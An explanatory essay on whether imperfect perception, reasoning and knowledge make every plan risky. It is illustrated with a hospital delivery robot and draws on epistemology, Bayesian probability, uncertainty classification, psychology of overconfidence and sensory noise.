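# Whether uncertainty in perception and reasoning makes every plan risky

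## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do without knowing exactly what state the world is in or what one's actions will bring about. A common claim about such planning is that no plan is certain to reach its goal, because planners have imperfect senses, sometimes reason badly and rely on knowledge that may be wrong. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a cautious version: under uncertainty an agent "typically cannot guarantee to satisfy its goals". A bolder version, without "typically", is that every plan carries risk, however careful or confident the agent is. Whether the bolder version is true depends a good deal on what "risk" means.

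### Terms and an example

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some state of affairs, its goal. People, companies and robots are all agents. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The definition includes rules because an agent that does not know what will happen cannot settle every step beforehand, as *Planning Under Uncertainty* (the same chapter in an earlier edition) points out. "Go to the room, and if the door is locked, call the nurse" is one plan, and a locked door makes it fail only if calling the nurse fails too.

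A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that obeys the rules of probability. A robot's credence is a number that it stores and acts on. A guarantee is a proof that a plan reaches its goal in every case allowed by stated assumptions. The proof does not establish how likely those assumptions are to hold.

Take a hospital robot that must carry medicine to the right one of two rooms. Its camera reads the door sign correctly 95% of the time, its dose calculation is right 99.9% of the time, and its map is current with probability 98%. If the errors are independent and each one is fatal to the delivery, the probability of success is

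0.95 × 0.999 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93,

or about seven failures in a hundred. Both assumptions are simplifications. With only two rooms, for instance, an outdated map and a misread sign might cancel out and bring the robot to the right door by luck.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Perception is noisy.
2. Reasoning can go wrong.
3. Background knowledge may be false.
4. The success of any plan depends on something that the agent believes through perception, reasoning or background knowledge.
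5. So the agent cannot rule out that the plan will fail.
6. So every plan carries risk.

The sign, the dose and the map give the robot one weakness of each sort. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same textbook, describes a delivery robot in a similar position. It cannot tell from looking down a corridor where it is or who is behind the doors, and at best it can have a probability distribution over the possibilities. The textbook allows for exceptions, such as some board games or a factory floor, where an agent may know the state of the world exactly. A defender of the first premise would reply that some doubt remains even for the chess program, because it depends on someone having entered the moves correctly.

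Premise 4 should cover only goals that some possible outcome would fail to meet. If the goal is "either deliver the medicine or fail to", every outcome meets it, so the planner's beliefs don't matter. The change is small because nobody needs a plan for a goal that every outcome meets.

The step to (5) relies on fallibilism, the view that a belief can be justified, or even known, when the grounds for it leave room for error. The step also requires that the grounds for each belief the plan rests on leave such room. The fact that some signs are misread does not by itself show that a particular reading might be wrong.

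The premises cover only errors in what the agent believes. They leave out uncertainty about the effects of actions, which *Agent Design Space* separates from uncertainty about the state of the world. If a wheel can slip at random, the robot may fail even when all its beliefs are correct. This randomness would support the conclusion that the plan is risky even without premises 1 to 3.

### Chance and reasonable doubt

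"Risk" can mean a chance in the world, which is a probability of failure fixed by the situation, whatever anyone thinks about it. It can also mean reasonable doubt, which is the credence in failure that an agent's evidence supports. Structural engineers have argued for decades over a similar distinction. According to *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025), some engineers read a building's failure probability as the average number of failures one would observe in a group of similar buildings, while others read it as a degree of belief that reflects the decision maker's information.

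Statement (6) follows from (5) if "risk" means credence in failure, but not if it means the chance of failure. Suppose that this morning the robot's map is current, the camera has read the sign correctly, the dose is right, and nothing in the corridor can stop the delivery. The chance of failure is then zero. But the robot cannot tell this morning from one when the map is out of date, so its credence in failure should stay at about 0.07. Statement (5) is true because the robot cannot rule out failure, but (6) is false as a claim about chance.

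The product of two large numbers doesn't depend on chance, but someone who has multiplied them by hand may still be right to be only 99% sure of the answer.

If risk means reasonable doubt, (6) follows from (5) and one further rule, that an agent should give some positive credence to whatever it cannot rule out. Philosophers call this rule regularity. The argument needs it because a possible event can have probability zero. For example, a dart that lands at random on a board hits some exact point, although each point had probability zero beforehand. Regularity is a modest requirement for the short list of errors that threaten the robot.

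If risk means reasonable doubt, the argument's conclusion is about the agent as well as the plan, and two agents can rightly attach different risks to the same delivery. The technician who updated the map last night, for example, has less to doubt than the robot. Reasonable doubt is still the kind of risk that matters for choosing, because, as *Planning with Uncertainty* notes, an agent's beliefs and observations are the only information it has about the world when it must act.

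### Three readings of "irreducible"

People who accept the argument often add that the risk is irreducible. Here *r*(*e*) is the risk that remains after an effort *e*, where effort covers better sensors, more checks, longer thought and switching to another plan. The claim that risk is irreducible can mean any of the following.

- **Non-zero reading:** *r*(*e*) is greater than 0 for every *e*, though it may be made as small as one likes.
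- **Floor reading:** there is a fixed level *d* above 0 such that *r*(*e*) is at least *d* for every *e*.
- **Resource reading:** a given agent, with its time, senses and computing power, can afford only some efforts, and none of those brings *r*(*e*) below some level.

The four premises support at most the non-zero reading. Going from "every plan has some risk" to "there is some minimum amount of risk that every plan has" is the same mistake as going from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother". Risks of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on are all positive, but no positive number is below all of them. The resource reading is more modest than the floor reading and often more useful. *Agent Design Space* observes that a delivery robot cannot think for long about how to get round a person in its path. Better routes may exist, but the robot has to move before it could find them.

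Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small mathematical example in which all three patterns appear. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. At place A, an agent can collect as many labels as it likes, but each is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one. At place B, each label matches the hidden coin 90% of the time (Young lets this figure vary). The agent has to predict a label at B. Young measures the agent's uncertainty in nats (a fair toss has 0.693) and asks how much of it comes from not knowing the hidden result.

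If all the data come from A, the remaining uncertainty has a floor of 0.368 nats, whether the agent takes ten samples or ten billion. If the agent can look at B, the uncertainty after *k* looks is at most 0.6 to the power *k*, or about 0.006 after ten looks, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. If only a small share of an otherwise useless stream of samples comes from B, the uncertainty still shrinks towards zero in principle. But with a share of one in a million, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 samples. An agent that can take only that many samples cannot get below that level, although more samples would reduce the uncertainty further.

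So whether a floor exists depends on which efforts are permitted. Anyone who asserts the floor reading without limits has to show that no sensor, new data source or other plan would help, and the four premises include no such claim.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

One argument for a floor is that some uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it is attributed to chance in the process itself and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, so more evidence or thought could in principle remove it. The distinction is standard in risk analysis. For example, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) tells analysts to address and communicate both kinds.

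Specialists disagree about whether the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty exists in the world. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, hold that it does. For them, aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure being studied, and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the engineer, who is "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In their simplest example, a structure's strength varies around a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and its load varies around a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength, which has a probability of about 0.0027 if the engineer knows the means and standard deviations exactly. If the true mean strength were 45, the probability would be about 0.010, and if it were 55, about 0.0006. Li and colleagues want engineers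 to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate, so that doubt about a probability is not absorbed into the probability itself.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a finer model, and aleatory if not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, take their conclusion to be that the label is a subjective choice, used to tell others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. The coin toss, a standard example of chance, shows why this view is appealing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice*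 (2026) treats the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining a model.

The label is still not arbitrary. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, a paper from earthquake research, argues that different models classify the same source of uncertainty differently, but that the classification is unambiguous once the analyst has picked a model.

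A more recent criticism is that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and measures an agent's uncertainty by the loss it expects from the action that looks best to it. The irreducible part is the loss it would still expect after unlimited new data. Its size depends on what counts as a loss and on how the agent gathers data and learns from them. Young's hidden coin gives an example of uncertainty that fits neither category. When labels at B match the coin every time, a single look at B removes all the uncertainty, so it cannot be chance. But no amount of data from A reduces it, so it also fails the usual test for epistemic uncertainty, which is that more of the same data would shrink it.

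These critics seem right about how people use the labels, and that weakens the argument for a floor. Real chance may well exist in nature, and a plan that depends on a truly random event has a risk that no knowledge can remove (though another plan might avoid the event). But people building risk models often label uncertainty "aleatory" only where they stopped looking for causes, so the label doesn't show that there is a floor.

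The robot's three figures mix different kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who has tested the camera will probably treat the 5% of misread signs as chance, but a record of glare and viewing angle might explain most of them. The map is either current or not, so the 2% reflects missing knowledge. The dose involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Given the patient's weight and the prescription, only one answer is correct. There may also be a fourth error that nobody listed, such as a mislabelled bottle. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* classifies such doubts separately as "ontological" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right variables. However, Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that human minds cannot keep every doubt open at once, so they reduce most doubts to a probability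 or a plain belief.

The distinction also affects how probabilities combine. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that a model that misclassifies it may leave out this dependence. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries with the same map. If an analyst treats the 2% as independent for each delivery, the calculated probability that all ten fail is about three in a trillion. But the map is either current for all ten or out of date for all ten, so the probability that all ten fail is at least 2%.

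## Whether any belief that a plan depends on can be certain

The argument that no plan is safe assumes fallibilism. A plan could be an exception only if every belief it depends on were certain. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such beliefs, and about what "certain" should mean.

### Fallibilism and scepticism

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "fallibilism" in the 1890s. He held that reasoning never yields absolute certainty or exactness, because people draw conclusions about whole populations from samples, which may be unrepresentative. Peirce had also spent about thirty years with the US Coast Survey, much of it measuring gravity, where taking more readings reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

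Peirce was a fallibilist, not a sceptic. A fallibilist thinks that people often have good reasons for their beliefs, but that these reasons stop short of proof. A sceptic about some subject thinks that nobody knows anything about it, or even that nobody has better reason to believe one thing about it than another. Peirce thought that a real doubt needs a reason, just as a belief does, and in 1868 he criticised Descartes for trying to begin philosophy by doubting everything.

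A fallibilist can judge some plans to be much better than others, while a thoroughgoing sceptic would have to treat all plans as equally arbitrary. When the hospital robot's camera reads the left-hand sign as the patient's, for example, the fallibilist will say that the robot has strong but imperfect reason to go left, and the sceptic will say that it has no more reason to go left than right.

### The case against a credence of 1

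Fallibilism doesn't say what credence an agent should have. Bayesians, who think that agents should revise their credences by the rules of probability, have an argument that it should almost never be 0 or 1. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which gives the credence in a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

Suppose the camera shows a wall where the robot's map has a corridor. Camera faults produce such an image 1% of the time when the map is current, and the camera shows such an image 50% of the time when the map is outdated. If the robot began with a credence of 0.98 that the map is current, its new credence is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0100), or about 0.49. If it began with a credence of 1, its new credence is 0.01 / 0.01, which is still 1. It must then attribute the image to a camera fault, and no number of further images like it will change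 its credence.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley called the resulting advice Cromwell's rule: assign a credence of 0 or 1 only to truths and falsehoods of logic. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley suggested giving even the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, perhaps one in a million, so that returning astronauts could change one's mind. An agent with full credence in the map could not learn from ordinary evidence that the map was wrong, but this does not show that the map may be wrong.

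Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that full certainty is also unattainable. He converts a probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and then to decibels by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

| Credence | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | about 13 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | about 20 |
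| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | about 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | about 50 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

On this scale, an agent updates on evidence by addition. An observation that is 100 times likelier if a hypothesis is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels whatever the agent's starting credence, so it raises a credence of 0.0001 (−40 decibels) to about 0.01 (−20 decibels). Raising a credence from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels of evidence, even though the probability barely changes, and raising it from there to 1 takes an infinite amount.

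The argument assumes that every observation could also have occurred if the hypothesis were false. If an observation were impossible unless the map was current, the likelihood ratio would be infinite, and making that observation once would raise the agent's probability that the map is current to 1. The assumption is reasonable for cameras and maps, but it is already a form of fallibilism and does not follow from the decibel scale.

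A further difficulty is that the standard Bayesian rule for learning, conditionalisation, makes an agent certain of whatever it learns about the world. When the agent learns *E*, it replaces each of its credences with its credence given *E*, so its credence in *E* becomes 1. Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative that lets an agent learn from evidence while remaining unsure of it. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, notes that some philosophers prefer Jeffrey's rule for this reason.

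Probability theory also needs 0 and 1. One of its axioms gives the whole set of possibilities a probability of 1, and mathematicians constantly rely on the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive cases adding up to 1. Yudkowsky accepts that without this they would have to rederive some theorems, but he replies that a real die is not infinitely certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it may land on its edge. That is true, but "the die shows a number from 1 to 6 or it doesn't" still has probability 1. The change of scale cannot settle the matter either, because the infinite entry in the table could mean that certainty is unreachable or that decibels are a flawed scale.

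Cromwell's rule is the more defensible position because it allows certainty about logic but not about the sign or the map. Oddly, the right dose also gets credence 1 under this rule, because it is a matter of logic, even though the robot's arithmetic can fail. Hume made a similar point about human calculation.

### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

People can feel certain of a belief and still be wrong. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments on this from 1977 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In one, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was correct. When they reported complete certainty, they were right only about 70 to 85% of the time.

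To check whether participants had just been careless with probabilities, the researchers asked for odds in a further experiment. Participants saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, picked the more common one in each, and stated the odds that they were right. Stated odds of up to about 3 to 1 roughly matched their accuracy. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90% of the time. In Yudkowsky's units, the accuracy of people who claimed 20 decibels justified about 4, and the accuracy of people who claimed 60 justified at most about 10.

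A twenty-minute lecture on odds did not remove the effect. The researchers also offered participants a bet on answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 39 of 42 were willing to take it, although it would have cost them money. So the participants probably meant the extreme odds they gave.

These figures do not apply directly to every planner. Results vary with the type of question and how researchers ask for confidence, and people tend to be underconfident on very easy questions. The same textbook reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right. Many experts are overconfident, though. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, 2024) examined more than 16,000 forecasts by economists, who were on average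 53% confident of being correct and were correct 23% of the time.

The experiments suggest that feeling certain is weak evidence of being right unless the person has a record of feedback on similar questions. They cannot show that no belief is certain, because a person who gets one in five of her "certain" answers wrong may still know her own name beyond doubt.

### Regularity and infinitely many possibilities

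Cromwell's rule is that agents should avoid credences of 0 or 1. Regularity is a strict version of this rule, which requires agents to give some positive credence to every possibility they cannot rule out.

One argument for regularity uses bets. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.5 that the patient is in the left room, and also 0.5 that the patient is in the left room *and* the map is current. Its credence that the patient is in the left room and the map is outdated is then 0. At the prices these credences imply, the robot will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the patient is in the left room, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the patient is there and the map is current. It loses £10 if the patient is there and the map is outdated, and otherwise breaks even, so it has no chance of a gain. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), which uses these stakes, gives a theorem that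 anyone whose credences violate regularity is open to bets of this kind.

Easwaran replies that an agent need not accept a bet priced at exactly its credence. When the expected gain is zero, the agent can look at the possible outcomes, see that it might lose and could not win, and refuse. This reply does not affect the usual betting argument for obeying the laws of probability. That argument concerns agents who are sure to lose, and they would still lose if each price shifted by a fraction of a penny.

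He also questions the claim that a credence of 0 can never rise. That claim depends on defining P(*A* given *B*) as P(*A* and *B*) divided by P(*B*), which has no value when P(*B*) is 0. Karl Popper and others treated conditional probability as basic instead. On their accounts, an agent can learn something it had given credence 0, and can then come to believe other things it had also given 0. Cromwell's warning still holds for ordinary evidence, such as the sight of a wall, which had a positive probability beforehand.

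The main objections to regularity come from cases with infinitely many possibilities. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2 to the power *n* for every *n*, so it is smaller than any positive number. Yet endless heads is as possible as any other sequence. Easwaran gives the more realistic example of a physical constant that an experiment has confined to a narrow range. If the scientist spreads her credence evenly over that range, no exact value within it can have a positive probability.

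Two philosophers, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, proposed in 1980 to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Mathematicians have a rigorous theory of such numbers, the hyperreals. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2007 that they do not help with the coin. As Easwaran sets out the argument, there are two fair coins. Someone tosses the first every second from second 1, and the second every second from second 2. Consider three events:

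- *A*: the first coin always lands heads.
- *A′*: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- *B*: the second coin always lands heads.

*A* and *B* should be equally probable, since both are endless runs of heads and the starting time should not matter. *B* and *A′* should be equally probable, since they concern tosses at exactly the same moments. But *A* requires one more head than *A′*, so P(*A*) = ½ P(*A′*). Together, these give P(*A*) = ½ P(*A*), so P(*A*) must be 0 and cannot be even a nonzero infinitesimal. Someone who wants to keep regularity can deny that the starting time makes no difference, but then two endless runs of heads with the same kind of coin differ in probability merely because one began a second later.

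Easwaran adds that one cannot calculate an infinitesimal probability for endless heads. The hyperreals include infinitely large whole numbers. If the coin lands heads on every toss up to *N*, where *N* is infinitely large, then it has landed heads on every ordinary toss, so the probability of endless heads must be at least (1/2)^*N*. But for any infinitesimal, some infinitely large *N* makes this bound larger than that infinitesimal. The probability would therefore have to lie above every infinitesimal and below every ordinary positive number, and no such value exists. He thinks the problem arises because the event depends on just the ordinary whole numbers, which cannot be singled out within the hyperreal system.

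If an endless run of heads gets credence 0, we need another way to distinguish it from a contradiction. Easwaran suggests using the set of possibilities or the conditional credences, which separate the two even when both have credence 0. Thong (2023) gives a counterexample to this and similar proposals. These proposals correctly rank possible events above impossible ones, but they misrank some mutually exclusive events that have the same positive credence.

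The philosopher Alan Hájek defends a broader departure from regularity. In *Staying Regular?*, he distinguishes the agent's possibilities, the sets of those possibilities to which it assigns a probability, and the sets to which it assigns a positive probability. Regularity requires all three to coincide. He argues that a rational agent may give a possibility credence 0 or no credence at all. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", where a real possibility gets a probability that is zero, infinitesimal, or vague, or gets no probability at all.

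Possibilities that nobody has thought of matter more to planners than the possibility of a coin landing heads forever. Until someone considers that a bottle might be mislabelled, the robot assigns no probability to that possibility, not even zero. A mislabelled bottle can still ruin the delivery, so an estimate of the plan's risk that leaves it out is too low.

The possibility of endless heads does matter for one kind of plan, tossing a fair coin until it lands tails. The coin could land heads forever, but the probability of failure is 0. If one grants the idealisation, this plan is a counterexample to the non-zero reading. An actual coin may have two heads, and an actual tosser will tire, so an agent carrying out the plan should still have some doubt. The objections do not affect the robot's short list of errors.

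### Acting on what one knows

Williamson also denies that knowledge leaves room for doubt. He takes an agent's evidence to be everything it knows, and he defines the evidential probability of a claim as its probability given all that evidence, so whatever the agent knows has probability 1. If the robot knows that its map is current, the map adds no risk to the delivery. Williamson can answer Cromwell's worry because agents can lose knowledge when they get misleading evidence, and the probability then falls below 1.

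The view has awkward consequences. *Giving your knowledge half a chance* considers a thousand fair coins that will be tossed independently tomorrow. It argues that, given what you know today, the probability that a coin will land tails is almost 1 if it will in fact land tails, and almost 0 if it will land heads. A planner can hardly use these probabilities, because they depend so heavily on results nobody has seen.

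In "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), David Lewis argues that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we may properly ignore. We may ignore few possibilities when a mistake would be disastrous, and none that someone is actually considering. A nurse may know that the medicine is in the cupboard until a colleague asks whether anyone has moved it. This view fits how people ordinarily talk about knowing, but it offers planners little reassurance. People assess a plan's risks by listing the ways it could go wrong, and on Lewis's account, doing so takes away their knowledge that it won't go wrong.

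In a 2008 paper, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that when a choice depends on some claim, a person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if they know it. Much ordinary criticism fits this rule. For example, people blame a driver who set off because he guessed that the bridge was open, but excuse one who knew it was.

The rule runs into trouble when an error would be very costly. Heil (2024), in *How to act on what you know*, discusses a case by Baron Reed. A psychologist asks you when Julius Caesar was born. A correct answer earns a jelly bean, a wrong one brings an extremely painful electric shock, and silence brings nothing. You know, though not with absolute certainty, that the answer is 100 BC. Heil gives the jelly bean a value of 1 and the shock −1,000. If knowledge has probability 1, answering is worth 1 and silence 0, so you should answer. Almost nobody thinks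 that you should. With a probability of 0.9 that you are right, answering is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1.

The answer would be worth giving only if the odds of being right were better than 1,000 to 1, or 30 decibels. People in the 1977 experiments readily claimed odds that high, but their accuracy seldom justified them.

One response is that the threat of the shock destroys your knowledge. Heil says that many philosophers reject this because they don't think what you know about Caesar can depend on what a psychologist will do to you. Williamson and Moritz Schulz give a subtler response, that when much is at stake, an agent should use only its most secure knowledge, such as what it knows that it knows. This gives the right result in the jelly bean case.

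Heil objects that this raises the standard for every belief at once, including those that hardly matter. In his example Ronda is choosing between a beautiful campsite far away and a plain one near home. While tired, she packed a hundred small items. After a night's sleep, she checked that the automatic cat feeder was on. If the feeder is off and she goes far away, the cat will die, at a cost of 5,000. By the strict standard each item has a probability of 0.7 of being in the bag and the feeder a probability of 0.99 of being on. A packed item is worth 15 at the far site and a missing one −20. At the near site, where she can fetch what she forgot, the values are 10 and −5. The totals are

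- far site: 100 × (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 400
- near site: 100 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) = 550.

So the danger to the cat makes Ronda worry about coffee and a plush deer, and these minor doubts keep her near home. Heil finds this plainly wrong, since Ronda accepted the small risk to the cat for good reason, and the coffee and the deer matter little.

His own proposal, Flexible Fallibilism, is that people may always rely on what they know, but how they may rely on it depends on the stakes. When little is at stake, they may treat it as certain. When much is at stake, they should weight it by the probability that they know it, judged from what they have perceived and from background facts such as how often their memory or instruments fail. When the stakes are moderate, they may round that probability. A belief needs this weighting only if a seriously bad outcome depends on it. So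 Ronda can treat the packed items as certain and keep the 1% doubt about the feeder. The far site then comes to 1,500 − 50 = 1,450 and the near site to 1,000, so she goes to the far site, as she wanted.

In Heil's example, a pilot relies on her altimeter to land an old plane in fog, but keeps a second altimeter on her phone in case the first one breaks. This describes careful planning well, but it concedes most of the fallibilist's position. When failure would do serious harm, the calculation is the same as if the pilot had used probabilities from the start. Heil replies that knowledge still matters because it identifies the beliefs an agent may treat as certain when the stakes are low. That seems right as an account of how to save effort. It also means that a robot delivering vitamins may be entitled to ignore a 2% chance that its map is wrong, while a robot delivering insulin must take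 the same chance into account.

### Goals that cannot fail

Some plans have goals that every outcome meets, so the claim that every plan depends on some uncertain belief is false if taken literally. A defender of the argument might still make that claim after granting the earlier points.

Even when an agent has already achieved its goal, it may not be certain that doing nothing will succeed. Suppose the robot's goal is to have visited the patient's room at least once today, and it went there this morning. Nothing can undo the visit, so the plan of doing nothing has no chance of failing. But the robot has to rely on its log to know about the visit, and the log may be wrong, so it can still reasonably doubt that the plan will succeed. If the goal is for the door to stay open, doing nothing can fail even if the robot correctly believes that the door is open now, because somebody may close it.

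The best candidates for plans that depend only on certain beliefs are those with goals about one's own present thoughts. A person who plans to think of the number seven has already thought of it in forming the plan. Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" is similar, since doubting that one is thinking is itself thinking. Easwaran allows for a similar exception when he suggests that it may be impossible for any agent to learn "I do not exist". A plan that requires only that the planner exists and is thinking cannot fail because the planner lacks a true belief about the world.

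These exceptions are narrow. To think of seven again in a minute, the same person has to stay awake and remember to do so.

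## Noise in perception and communication

Nearly every plan depends on something the agent has seen, measured or heard from someone else, and the argument's first premise is that these sources are noisy. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert (2008), in *Noise in the nervous system*, define noise as random or unpredictable disturbances that are not part of a signal. Noise alone does not determine how much risk remains, because an agent can often look again or ask someone to repeat a message.

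### Where sensory noise comes from

Some noise is already in the light before it reaches the eye. Light arrives in separate packets called photons, and even a steady lamp emits them at irregular moments. If the eye absorbs seven photons from a dim flash on average, the number in any one flash follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* photons is 7^*k* × e^(−7) / *k*!, and the probability of four or fewer is about 0.17. An observer who needs at least five photons to see a flash would therefore miss about one in six, however well her eyes and brain worked. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nobody could predict the count by learning more about the lamp, so this is one of the better candidates for aleatory uncertainty.

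The receptors also add noise. Rods, the retinal cells that work in near darkness, occasionally signal without any light. Sinauer's textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* notes that this signal is indistinguishable from one caused by a photon. To see a faint star reliably, an observer needs a few rods to absorb photons from it within about a tenth of a second.

Nerve cells also respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions. Channels in a cell's membrane open at random, which changes when the cell fires, and the amount of chemical transmitter passed between cells varies. *Cell anatomy and network input explain differences within but not between leech touch cells at two different locations* describes these sources of variation but points out that not all variation is noise. For instance, sensory cells adapt to recent conditions, so a changed response may be a useful adjustment.

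### Seeing a few photons

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) measured the faintest flashes that people could see under the best conditions. Between 54 and 148 photons of blue-green light had to reach the surface of the eye. The surface reflects 4% of them, the eye's lens and fluids absorb about half of the rest, and at least 80% of those that get to the retina pass straight through it. For the lower figure, that leaves at most

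54 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 5

photons for the rods to absorb, and for the higher figure about 14. According to Reichardt, in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*, about 500 rods were involved. If seven photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any two hit the same rod is only about 4%. A single photon must therefore be enough to activate a rod, an ability that Pugh (2018), in *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors to signal single photons*, calls astonishing. The observers nevertheless needed several active rods before they reported a flash.

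For decades, researchers did not know whether a person could notice a single photon, partly because ordinary light sources emit a varying number of photons. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. A camera detected one photon of the pair while the other travelled towards the participant's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for at least 35 minutes before each session, then bit on a bar to keep their heads still. In each trial they heard two beeps about 0.8 seconds apart, one of which coincided with a possible photon. They said which beep they thought it was, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then heard whether they were right.

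The camera registered exactly one photon in 2,420 of the 30,767 trials. In those trials, participants chose correctly 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing (P = 0.0545, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). When Tinsley and colleagues combined this result with one from a dimmed laser, P fell to 0.014. In the 242 trials with the highest confidence rating, participants were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001). This is fairly good evidence that people can sometimes detect one photon, though no participant's results were significant on their own. Confidence also tracked accuracy in these participants, who had trained for days with feedback.

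A perfect observer would have done little better overall. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that in only 6% of the selected trials did a photon reach the eye and produce a signal in the retina. An ideal detector would be right in those trials and guess in the others, so its accuracy would be

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53.

### Misses, false alarms and the Bayes error

Signal detection theory describes how an observer should decide whether a signal is present when noise can be mistaken for one. Suppose the hospital robot has a heat sensor to help it judge whether someone is behind a door. When nobody is there, the readings follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When someone is there, the curve is centered on 2 with the same spread. The curves overlap, so a reading of 1.2 could come from either situation. If the robot reports a person whenever the reading is above a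 set threshold, it can miss someone who is there or raise a false alarm when nobody is.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | All errors, if someone is there half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 26% |

A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. To reduce both, the robot needs a sensor whose two curves lie further apart. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"), and here it is 2.

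The Bayes error is the lowest error rate possible with the data an agent has. The agent reaches it by picking whichever state is more probable given the reading, so the Bayes error is the average probability of the other state. In the table it is 16%. If someone is behind the door only 10% of the time, the best threshold rises to about 2.1 and the Bayes error falls to 7%, but the robot then misses more than half of the people who are there. The rule with the lowest error rate can therefore be a bad one for a robot that might knock somebody over.

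Thresholds may also explain an old disagreement about vision. In the 1940s the Dutch physicist H. A. van der Velden concluded that two photons were enough for seeing, far fewer than Hecht and colleagues had found. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, suggested in 1956 that noise in the retina forces observers to choose how much evidence to demand, and that those who accept some false alarms can report fainter flashes. A laxer threshold does not mean better eyesight, though. In *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2013), participants needed between 181 and 3,051 photons to reach the eye in order to see half the flashes. Those who sometimes reported flashes that were not there tended to have a lower *d*′.

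An agent that has to decide on fixed data cannot get its error rate below the Bayes error, however long it thinks. In the single-photon trials the Bayes error was 47%, and it would have been lower with more photons in each flash. It is therefore evidence for an unavoidable minimum of error only if the agent cannot get more or better data.

### Reading the sign again

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of a robot whose sensor measures the distance to a wall as 3.1 metres. The reading should make the robot more confident in that distance but does not guarantee it, and the robot may need several readings before it can rely on the result.

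The hospital robot's camera misreads the door sign 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and the robot goes with the majority of three readings, it goes wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

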